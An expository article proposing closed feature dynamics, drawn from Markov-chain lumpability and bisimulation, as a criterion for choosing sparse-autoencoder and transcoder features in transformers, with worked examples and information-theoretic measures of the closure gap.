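# Closed dynamics as a criterion for choosing interpretability features

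## Features, layers and the question

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by breaking it into parts that people can understand. In language models, these parts are usually features, which are numbers that an auxiliary network computes from the model's internal activity. Researchers hope that each feature tracks a single recognisable property of the text, such as being in French. They mostly judge a set of features by how accurately it lets them reconstruct the original activity. Another test is based on how the features change from one layer of the model to the next. If the features at one layer are enough to predict those at the next, their dynamics are closed.

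Closure is still a proposal for how to choose features, combining ideas from probability theory and statistical physics with recent work on interpretability. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) reports the closest existing test. It covers the linear form of closure, in which each feature's value one layer later must be a weighted sum of the present features plus a contribution from outside.

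### A transformer as a sequence of states

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

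Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens: it reads from the residual streams of earlier tokens and writes to the stream of the present one. The MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each token position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are its neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, layer $\ell$ does this at token position $t$:

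$$\tilde{x}_\ell^{(t)} = x_\ell^{(t)} + \sum_h \mathrm{attn}_{\ell,h}\big(x_\ell^{(t)};\, x_\ell^{(1:t)}\big), \qquad x_{\ell+1}^{(t)} = \tilde{x}_\ell^{(t)} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(\tilde{x}_\ell^{(t)}\big).$$

The sum is over attention heads, which work in parallel, and $x_\ell^{(1:t)}$ denotes the streams of tokens 1 through $t$.

Because of the attention term, the vector at one position does not determine its own successor. Two texts can agree exactly at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ and differ there in layer $\ell+1$, since attention brought in different material from elsewhere. To get a state that does determine the next one, let $x_\ell$ hold the vectors of all token positions at once. A whole layer is then one function,

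$$x_{\ell+1} = F_\ell(x_\ell),$$

and a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, is a sequence of states $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ with depth in the role of time. There is no chance in $F_\ell$, though the function changes from layer to layer because each layer has its own weights.

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) also treats depth as time. Dhor and Chen do the same, but they follow a single token position and treat what attention adds there as an outside input. This keeps the state small but does not model how the other tokens develop.

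### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest way to read a state, number by number, fails in the residual stream because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and have a network with identical behaviour but different coordinates. The neurons inside an MLP are better candidates, since the nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, which distinguishes them from other directions in the space. But many of them respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

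The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at exact right angles but exponentially many at nearly right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect by training a small network to pack five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features packed this way interfere with each other, because reading along one feature's direction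 also picks up a little of its neighbours. Rare features seldom occur together, so this interference stays low.

How much can be read back from a network depends on the readout method as well as the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the example of two features in a single dimension. The best linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly if they are active rarely enough. Tools for finding features therefore include a nonlinear step.

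A neuron can acquire several meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$; if it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to build networks with readable neurons and instead extracted features after training.

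### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The standard extraction tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds an activation from a code in which few coordinates are active. An encoder turns the activation $x$ at one token position into a code $z$ with many more coordinates than $x$ has, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

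Each coordinate of $z$ is a feature, which many authors call a latent so as not to prejudge whether the network itself uses it. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that its feature contributes to the rebuilt activation, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises codes with much activity and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Without a demand for sparsity the problem would have no definite answer, because there are more unknown coordinates than known ones. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP with 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They chose a simple encoder on purpose, as a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model has no means of reading.

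Versions of the SAE differ chiefly in the function $\sigma$ and in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adds a penalty on the sum of the remaining ones, which has the side effect of shrinking them.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets all others to zero, so the designer fixes the number of active features directly.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which training learns separately for each feature.

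A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP sublayer's output from that sublayer's input. Its loss therefore contains $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2$ where the SAE has $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, and it approximates a step of the computation instead of describing a state as an SAE does. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders because the link between two SAE features on either side of an MLP changes with every input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer is the present activation of $i$ multiplied by the inner product of $i$'s decoder direction with $j$'s encoder direction. The inner product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. It is already something like a law connecting features, though it leaves out whatever the transcoder fails to predict.

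In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the features at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

and training minimises the squared error of these predictions, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. A feature that persists through ten layers then needs to appear only once, which makes the resulting diagrams much shorter. It also means that the features of one layer are not a full description of what happens next, since earlier features go on writing directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* points to a further risk. In a toy model whose true computation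 took several steps in sequence, cross-layer transcoders could turn it into a sum of single steps with the same outputs, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

### What a feature map keeps

All these tools provide a feature map, a function $\varphi_\ell$ that takes the full state at layer $\ell$ to its features:

$$z_\ell = \varphi_\ell(x_\ell).$$

For an SAE, $\varphi_\ell$ is the encoder, applied at every token position. It usually discards information, despite its many coordinates. GPT-2 small, an early language model much used in this research, has a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If a TopK encoder keeps 64 features at each position, small changes to a typical activation leave the same 64 features active. Keeping their values fixed puts only 64 constraints on the activation's 768 numbers, so the activation can move slightly in at least 704 independent directions without changing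 its code. A map that treats different detailed states as the same is a coarse-graining.

Measuring what such a map loses requires three quantities from information theory. They apply to random variables, and for a text drawn at random, the state and the features at layer $\ell$ are random variables $X_\ell$ and $Z_\ell$. The entropy $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$ is the average uncertainty about $Z$, which is one bit for a fair coin. The mutual information $I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid X)$ is how much learning $X$ reduces that uncertainty on average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z P(z)\log_2\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$ is the average penalty, in bits, for predicting with the distribution $Q$ when the true one is $P$, and it is zero only if the two are equal. The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is how much learning $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ on average when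 $Z$ is already known.

### Many dictionaries for the same activations

Training does not always arrive at the same features, so there is a choice to make between them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share was 42 per cent in dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP of the small model Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary still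 had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so they cannot all be dismissed as noise.

Other measurements are more favourable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features of TopK dictionaries trained on language-model activations, and argue that good design can make features consistent. That average could still include a large minority of poor matches, or even a majority of middling ones, so the conflict with Paulo and Belrose is smaller than it looks. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed results, from 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly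 every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features mattered little for reconstruction or for predicting the next token. Together, they spanned much the same region of activation space in each run, which suggests that the runs divided the same region into different features.

Dictionary size changes the features too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate one reason with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape needs six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have one feature for each of the nine combinations, so that only one is active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. They found such combinations in real dictionaries, including an "Einstein" feature that broke down into parts such as "scientist"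 and "Germany". Larger dictionaries also contained features that were missing from the smaller ones, so choosing the smallest dictionary does not solve the problem.

Choosing the dictionary with the best training loss also doesn't guarantee the right one. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial case from Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from two random clouds in 100 dimensions, so there are two true features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features gets a better loss than the best two-feature dictionary.

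Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation between seeds to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. Dhor and Chen point out that the loss covers only the activations of one layer and leaves out both the computation that produced them and the computation that will use them. Both accounts can be right, since the many optima allow runs to reach different solutions and no term in the loss rewards features that fit the network's next step. Whether adding such a term would make the runs agree is a separate question that needs experiments.

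### Laws that leave out the details

Gases are a familiar example from physics of choosing a description by how well the quantities in it predict their own future values. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules. If two bottles of air are connected by a narrow valve, gas flows from the higher pressure to the lower until the two are equal. An engineer who knows the pressures, the temperatures and the sizes of the bottles and the valve can work out how fast this happens without knowing where any molecule is. The present speed of a single molecule is not enough to predict its speed a moment later, because that depends on which other molecules it is about to hit. This is true even though its speed is as real a quantity as the pressure and could in principle be measured as exactly.

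Do the features of a language model behave like the pressure or like the single molecule? Suppose the features at layer 10 indicate that a text is a question and mentions France, and a feature at layer 11 stands for "the answer is a capital city". If the layer 11 feature is active for only some of the texts with exactly this code at layer 10, something the layer 10 features don't capture made the difference. It might be a detail the encoder rounded away or a whole concept missing from the dictionary. This can happen even when the reconstruction error is low, because a small detail in the activation can still determine what the next layer does. If the code at layer 10 always determines the code at layer 11, one could write down a rule for computing the second from the first and ignore the rest of the activation, at least for that step.

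## Lumpability: when merged states still form a Markov chain

Probability theory has an exact answer to a simpler version of this question, in which the detailed system is a Markov chain. A Markov chain moves at random between states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. This is called the Markov property. If the number of states is finite, a transition matrix $P$ describes the chain completely. The entry $P(x,x')$ is the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ in one step, so each row adds up to 1.

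Suppose we partition the states of a Markov chain into groups, so that each state is in exactly one group, and observe only the group. If $X_t$ is the state at time $t$, then $Z_t = \varphi(X_t)$ is its group, and the sequence $Z_0, Z_1, \dots$ is the merged process. The merged process is often not Markov, even though the underlying chain is, because earlier groups can be evidence about which state in the present group the chain is in. *A Markovian function of a Markov chain* (Burke and Rosenblatt, 1958) studies when the merged process is Markov.

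### The Kemeny–Snell condition

A chain is lumpable for a partition if the merged process is a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities, for every distribution of the starting state. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, restate the standard test from Kemeny and Snell's *Finite Markov Chains* (1976). For every pair of groups $G$ and $G'$, the total

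$$P(x, G') = \sum_{x' \in G'} P(x,x')$$

must be the same for every state $x$ in $G$. These common totals are the entries of the merged chain's transition matrix $Q$. Two states in $G$ may still favour different members of $G'$, since only the totals have to agree.

The condition is sufficient because, when the totals agree, every state in the current group gives the same probabilities for the next group, so evidence about the exact state doesn't improve the prediction. The condition is also necessary. If two states in $G$ have different totals, starting the chain in each of them gives different probabilities for the second group, even though the first group is $G$ both times, so no single matrix $Q$ fits both starts.

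Take three states with the transition matrix

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the groups $A = \{1\}$ and $B = \{2,3\}$. State 2 moves to $A$ with probability 0.4, and so does state 3. Their totals for staying in $B$ are $0.6 + 0 = 0.6$ and $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$. The chain is therefore lumpable, and

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

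Now change the third row to $(0.1, 0.4, 0.5)$. State 2 still returns to $A$ with probability 0.4, but state 3 does so with probability only 0.1. From state 1, the chain is equally likely to enter $B$ at state 2 or state 3, so after the history $A, B$ the probability of returning to $A$ is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25.$$

If the chain stays in $B$ for another step, the two states are no longer equally likely. The probability of staying in $B$ and being in state 2 is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, and for state 3 it is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Dividing by their sum, 0.75, gives $\tfrac{2}{3}$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}$. After the history $A, B, B$ the probability of returning to $A$ is then

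$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.1 = 0.30.$$

The present group is $B$ in both cases, so the merged process has memory. Conditioning on a fixed number of past steps doesn't remove this memory. After a third step in $B$ the probability is about 0.33, and it rises towards 0.4 as the run in $B$ gets longer, because a chain that has stayed in $B$ for a long time is almost certainly in state 2.

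The condition often holds because of symmetry. Atay and colleagues apply this to models of opinion in which, at each step, one person copies another's view or, with some probability, adopts the opposite one. With 100 people and two opinions there are $2^{100}$ possible states. If all pairs are equally likely to meet, swapping any two people changes none of the probabilities, and the number of people who hold the first opinion is a Markov chain with 101 states. If the people live in two communities of 50 and mostly meet others in their own community, that number is generally no longer a Markov chain, because the probabilities also depend on where those people live. Counting each community separately restores the Markov property but requires $51 \times 51 = 2{,}601$ states. So a description that fails the test may only need one more variable. The condition can also hold without symmetry, as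 in the first matrix above, where states 2 and 3 have quite different rows but can still be merged.

### Strong and weak lumpability

The Kemeny–Snell condition tests for strong lumpability, which requires the merged process to be Markov for every starting distribution. Weak lumpability requires this for at least one. Changing the third row once more, to $(0.1, 0.15, 0.75)$, gives a chain that is weakly but not strongly lumpable. The probabilities of moving to $A$ from states 2 and 3 are still 0.4 and 0.1, so the condition fails. But if the chain starts in state 1, it again enters $B$ at either state with equal probability. After another step, it is in state 2 with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.375$ and in state 3 with probability $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. The two states stay equally likely for as long as the chain remains in $B$, so its probability of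 returning to $A$ at each step is 0.25, and the merged process is Markov.

The result is different if the same chain starts in state 2. The chain never moves directly from state 2 to state 3, so until it leaves $B$ it is in state 2 and moves to $A$ with probability 0.4 at each step. Once it has visited $A$, the probability of moving from $B$ to $A$ is 0.25. The histories $B, B, B$ and $B, A, B$ therefore give different predictions, even though both end in $B$ after the same number of steps.

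*Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with card shuffling. A dealer repeatedly moves the top card of a deck to a random position, possibly back to the top, and an observer sees only the top card. The sequence of top cards is a Markov chain if the deck starts in a uniformly random order, but not if it starts in a known order, say queen, jack, ace, king. If the observer sees the queen three times in a row, the jack must still be second, so it comes up next with probability $\tfrac{3}{4}$. If the observer sees queen, jack, queen, the jack has moved to a random place below the queen. It is second with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$, so it comes up next with probability $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}$.

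If a chain can get from any state to any other, testing it for weak lumpability requires checking only the stationary distribution, the one that a step of the chain leaves unchanged. Peng (1996) restates a theorem of Kemeny and Snell that if some starting distribution makes the merged process Markov, then the stationary distribution does too, with the same transition matrix $Q$. The chain with the row $(0.1, 0.4, 0.5)$ therefore fails for every start, because its stationary distribution gives positive probability to the histories $A, A, B$ and $A, B, B$, which lead to different return probabilities, 0.25 and 0.30.

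### Lumpability in terms of information

Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, express both kinds of lumpability through entropy. They consider a chain that is in its stationary distribution, can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle. Write $H(Z_1 \mid X_0)$ for the average uncertainty about the next group that remains when the present state is known, and $H(Z_1 \mid Z_0)$ for what remains when only the present group is known. The entropy rate $\bar H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the next group given all the groups so far. It lies between the other two:

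$$H(Z_1 \mid X_0) \;\le\; \bar H(Z) \;\le\; H(Z_1 \mid Z_0).$$

The chain is weakly lumpable exactly when $\bar H(Z) = H(Z_1 \mid Z_0)$, meaning that earlier groups don't improve the prediction of the next group once the current group is known. It is strongly lumpable exactly when $H(Z_1 \mid X_0) = H(Z_1 \mid Z_0)$, meaning that knowing the full current state doesn't improve the prediction either. This second equality is computed under the stationary distribution, but it guarantees the Markov property for every starting distribution because every state has positive stationary probability. If two states in the same group had different probabilities of moving to some group, $H(Z_1 \mid X_0)$ would be smaller than $H(Z_1 \mid Z_0)$.

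The difference between the two outer quantities is the conditional mutual information $I(Z_1; X_0 \mid Z_0)$. Atay and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$I(Z_{t+1}; X_t \mid Z_t) = I(Z_{t+1}; Z_{<t} \mid Z_t) + I(Z_{t+1}; X_t \mid Z_t, Z_{<t}),$$

where $Z_{<t}$ stands for all groups before time $t$. The first term on the right is the memory of the merged process. The second is what the state reveals about the next group beyond anything in the history of groups. For the three versions of the example, the values in bits are:

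| Third row of $P$ | $H(Z_1 \mid X_0)$ | $\bar H(Z)$ | $H(Z_1 \mid Z_0)$ | Lumpable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.984 | strongly |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.886 | 0.928 | 0.932 | no |
| (0.1, 0.15, 0.75) | 0.813 | 0.874 | 0.874 | weakly only |

In the chain that isn't lumpable, knowing the full state improves prediction by 0.046 bits, and the earlier groups provide only about 0.004 bits of that improvement. In the weakly lumpable chain, knowing the full state improves prediction by 0.061 bits, and the earlier groups provide none of it. Testing the merged process for memory is therefore a poor way to find out whether the grouping has discarded useful information. Finding out requires comparing predictions from the groups with predictions from the full state. Later work calls a difference of zero informational closure.

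Geiger and Temmel also consider merged processes in which the next group depends on the last $k$ groups instead of only the present one. Exact lumpability is rare even under this looser condition. They cite Gurvits and Ledoux's result that the lumpable chains are nowhere dense among all chains, which means that arbitrarily close to any chain there is a non-lumpable chain whose immediate neighbours are also not lumpable.

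### Bisimulation and the search for groups

Computer scientists use the Kemeny–Snell condition under the name probabilistic bisimulation, which Larsen and Skou introduced, to shrink models of random systems before verifying them. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) defines it for chains whose states carry labels recording the properties the user cares about. A partition is a bisimulation if any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group, as Kemeny and Snell require, and also have the same label.

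Merging all of a chain's states into one group always satisfies strong lumpability, because the next group is certain, but it leaves nothing to predict. Lumpability alone therefore can't show that a description is useful. The labels rule out this trivial solution, because one can look for the coarsest strongly lumpable partition that keeps differently labelled states apart.

The usual method starts with one group per label, splits any group whose states have different totals, and repeats until no group needs splitting. If state 1 in the example has one label and states 2 and 3 have another, the method makes no splits for the original matrix. With either of the altered rows, it separates state 2 from state 3, which leaves the full chain. This happens even for the weakly lumpable version, because bisimulation must hold for every starting state.

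### Approximate lumpability

Exact equality is fragile, since a tiny change to one probability can break it. The natural relaxation is to let the totals within a group differ a little. Let $\delta$ be the largest error, over all states $x$, in using the row of $Q$ for $x$'s group as the probabilities of the next group:

$$\delta = \max_x \; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{G'} \big| P(x,G') - Q(\varphi(x),G') \big|.$$

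If the initial group probabilities are correct, the merged chain's probability for any set of groups is off by at most $k\delta$ after $k$ steps. Each step adds an error of at most $\delta$, and applying $Q$ to the existing error can't increase it.

This bound is a worst case, because errors build up only in chains whose starting state still affects the distribution many steps later. Suppose the third row of the example is $(0.38, 0.12, 0.5)$, so that states 2 and 3 return to $A$ with probabilities 0.4 and 0.38, and let $Q$ use 0.39 for both. Then $\delta = 0.01$, and the bound after ten steps is 0.1. But an error in the probability of being in $A$ is multiplied by only $0.5 - 0.39 = 0.11$ at each step, so the total error never exceeds $0.01/(1-0.11) \approx 0.011$.

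*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) proves a bound that also grows linearly with the number of steps, but for the harder task of estimating the probabilities of all the original states from the merged chain. The method divides each group's probability among its members in fixed proportions. With equal proportions in $B$, the one-step error for the original, strongly lumpable example is 0.1, even though the merged chain predicts the groups perfectly. A positive error of this kind is therefore not evidence that the groups lack a rule of their own. For the weakly lumpable version, the error is zero because that chain preserves equal proportions.

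The bounds so far concern the distribution at a single time. For whole sequences of labels, Spork and colleagues use $\varepsilon$-bisimulation. Two states are $\varepsilon$-bisimilar if they have the same label and each can match the other's moves, going to states that are themselves $\varepsilon$-bisimilar, except for a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The probabilities that they give to any set of label sequences over $k$ steps then differ by at most

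$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

Spork and colleagues give an example that reaches this limit exactly. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about 0.10 after 10 steps and 0.63 after 100.

When the number of steps is unlimited, small differences between states can have large effects. In another of their examples, three states are $\varepsilon$-bisimilar to each other for an arbitrarily small positive $\varepsilon$, but their probabilities of ever reaching a certain goal are 0, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 1. If the states that can't reach the goal have a label of their own, the difference is at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps until the chain reaches either the goal or one of those states.

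Tolerance also makes it harder to choose the groups. Spork and colleagues describe a line of states in which each is $\tfrac{1}{n}$-bisimilar to the next, yet the state at one end never moves to a certain target and the state at the other end always does. States therefore can't be grouped just by whether they are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, because small differences can add up to a large one. A state in the middle may fit with either neighbour but not with both at once, so there may be several equally good partitions and no single coarsest one. Checking a given partition only requires comparing the rows within each group, but finding one is harder. Exact bisimilarity can be computed efficiently, whereas Spork and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether two states can share a group in some partition that meets the tolerance, so no efficient method is known.

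## Applying lumpability to the layers of a transformer

The full activation states of a transformer form a Markov chain in which every transition probability is 0 or 1 and the transition rule differs at each layer. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (2025) proves the Markov property for residual networks, whose layers add their outputs to a running sum.

### The condition for a single layer

Since the probabilities are all 0 or 1, the Kemeny–Snell condition means that states with the same features at layer $\ell$ must lead to states with the same features at layer $\ell+1$. In other words, there must be a rule $g_\ell$ such that

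$$\varphi_{\ell+1}\big(F_\ell(x)\big) = g_\ell\big(\varphi_\ell(x)\big) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

The left side is the result of running the layer and then computing the features. The right side is the result of computing the features first and then applying the rule to them, without using the activations again. Features are closed at layer $\ell$ if some rule makes the two sides equal for every state. Two states with equal features at layer $\ell$ but different features at layer $\ell+1$ are enough to show that no such rule exists.

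Atay and colleagues use the same equation to define a level of description, but with one map and one rule for all steps. In a transformer, both have to vary from layer to layer, since the dictionaries for layers 10 and 11, for example, are usually separate. If the equation holds at every layer, the rules can be chained, and the features at the first layer determine those at the last.

Which states "all $x$" should include depends on the purpose. If the goal is to describe what a network does with ordinary text, the rule only has to hold for activations that ordinary text produces. Researchers who edit activations to test an explanation also need the rule to hold for the edited activations.

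If we can choose a separate map for each layer, we can satisfy the condition in a useless way. For any feature of the last layer, such as the predicted token, we can define the feature at every earlier layer as the value it will have at the last layer. Each $g_\ell$ then copies that value, and closure is exact. But computing the feature at layer 3 requires running the rest of the network, so the encoder now contains the computation we wanted to explain. Closure is only informative if the encoders are simple, as those of SAEs are.

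### Measuring the distance from closure

For discrete codes, the closure gap measures how much the full state would improve the prediction of the next features:

$$I(Z_{\ell+1}; X_\ell \mid Z_\ell) = H(Z_{\ell+1} \mid Z_\ell) - H(Z_{\ell+1} \mid X_\ell).$$

The last term is zero because $X_\ell$ determines $X_{\ell+1}$ and therefore $Z_{\ell+1}$. So the gap is simply

$$H(Z_{\ell+1} \mid Z_\ell),$$

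the uncertainty about the next features that remains when the present ones are known. In an ordinary Markov chain, some of this uncertainty would be real chance. In a transformer, all of it comes from details that the features leave out.

Suppose a fifth of all texts have the code "is a question, mentions France" at layer 10, and the feature for "the answer is a capital city" is active at layer 11 for 90 per cent of them. The uncertainty for this code is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits. If the other codes leave no uncertainty, the gap is a fifth of that, about 0.09 bits.

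Estimating the gap from data requires codes that occur more than once. With 64 active features out of tens of thousands, nearly every activation may have a unique code. A table of codes and their successors would then list one successor for each code, and the estimated gap would be zero for any dictionary, even a random one. A rule for predicting successors from codes therefore has to be tested on texts that were not used to fit it.

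A further difficulty is that SAE codes aren't discrete, since an active feature can have any positive value. Suppose a feature's next value is its present value plus one-thousandth of an independent continuous quantity that the features leave out. One could predict the next value almost perfectly from the present one, but the gap would be infinite, because the two values together determine the missing quantity exactly. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same problem with the mutual information between a deterministic network's input and its hidden layers. With activation functions such as tanh or the sigmoid, this mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs and a constant independent of the weights for discrete inputs.

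Rounding the codes makes the gap finite, but its size then depends on how coarsely one rounds. Another option is to record only which features are active. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) gives examples of small networks that turn a continuous input into one of two values, so the output has at most one bit of entropy. But an on-off code discards the strength of each feature, which may matter to the next layer.

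For continuous codes it is more practical to measure a prediction error:

$$\varepsilon_\ell = \min_g \; \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|Z_{\ell+1} - g(Z_\ell)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|Z_{\ell+1} - \mathbb{E}Z_{\ell+1}\|^2}.$$

This is the fraction of the next features' variance that the present features don't explain. It is 0 if the features are closed and 1 if the best prediction is always the average. Dividing by the variance matters because always predicting "inactive" is right 99 per cent of the time for a feature that is active on one token in a hundred.

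Nobody can search through all functions $g$, so a researcher picks a type of predictor, such as a linear map or a small network. A large error may only show that the predictor is too weak. A useful control is to train the same type of predictor on the full activation state. If it does no better, the features leave out nothing that this type of predictor could have used.

An average can also hide rare failures. If a rule is badly wrong for one text in 10,000, the average error may barely change. Atay and colleagues suggest the largest error over a chosen set of states instead:

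$$\delta = \sup_{x} \big\|\varphi_{\ell+1}(F_\ell(x)) - g_\ell(\varphi_\ell(x))\big\|.$$

This would reveal the failure, provided that the set included such a text.

### Closed features and Markov features

*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) points out that under strong lumpability, neither the hidden details of the present state nor the earlier groups affect the prediction. A small example shows that these two requirements are distinct for a network's features.

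Let the state be two bits, $a$ and $b$, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each layer computes

$$a' = a \oplus b, \qquad b' = b,$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The layer therefore flips $a$ if $b$ is 1 and leaves it alone if $b$ is 0.

If $b$ is the only feature, it is closed, because its next value equals its present value. The feature $a$ isn't closed by itself, because $a'$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of $a$. Its gap is 1 bit, the largest possible for a binary feature.

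Feature $a$ isn't Markov either. After two layers its value is

$$a'' = a' \oplus b' = a \oplus b \oplus b = a,$$

so it always returns to where it started. Someone who knows only $a'$ can't predict $a''$, but someone who also remembers $a$ can predict it with certainty. The two earlier values reveal whether the layer flips the bit, and therefore reveal $b$.

Suppose instead that each layer has its own bit. The state contains $a$ and independent bits $b_0, b_1, b_2, \dots$, and layer $\ell$ computes $a_{\ell+1} = a_\ell \oplus b_\ell$ while leaving the other bits unchanged. The successive values of $a$ are then independent, like tosses of a fair coin. Earlier values don't help predict the next one, so $a$ is Markov. But the full state still determines the next value, and $a$ alone still gives no information about it, so the gap remains 1 bit.

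Atay and colleagues' division of the gap into what the features' own history can supply and what it can't puts the two versions at opposite extremes. From the second step on, the values in bits are:

| Feature | Closure gap | Part that history supplies | Markov | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| $a$, same $b$ at every layer | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| $a$, new $b$ at every layer | 1 | 0 | yes | no |

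In the version with a single $b$, recording the last two values of $a$ instead of only the last one makes the description closed. With a new bit $b_\ell$ at every layer, no number of recorded values of $a$ is enough, so the description has to include $b_\ell$ itself.

*Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (Jost, 2015) lists four criteria for a self-contained higher-level description, which Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues had compared for discrete systems. If the underlying dynamics are deterministic, three of the four are equivalent, including the existence of a rule $g$ and a closure gap of zero. The fourth, the Markov property, follows from the others but doesn't imply them.

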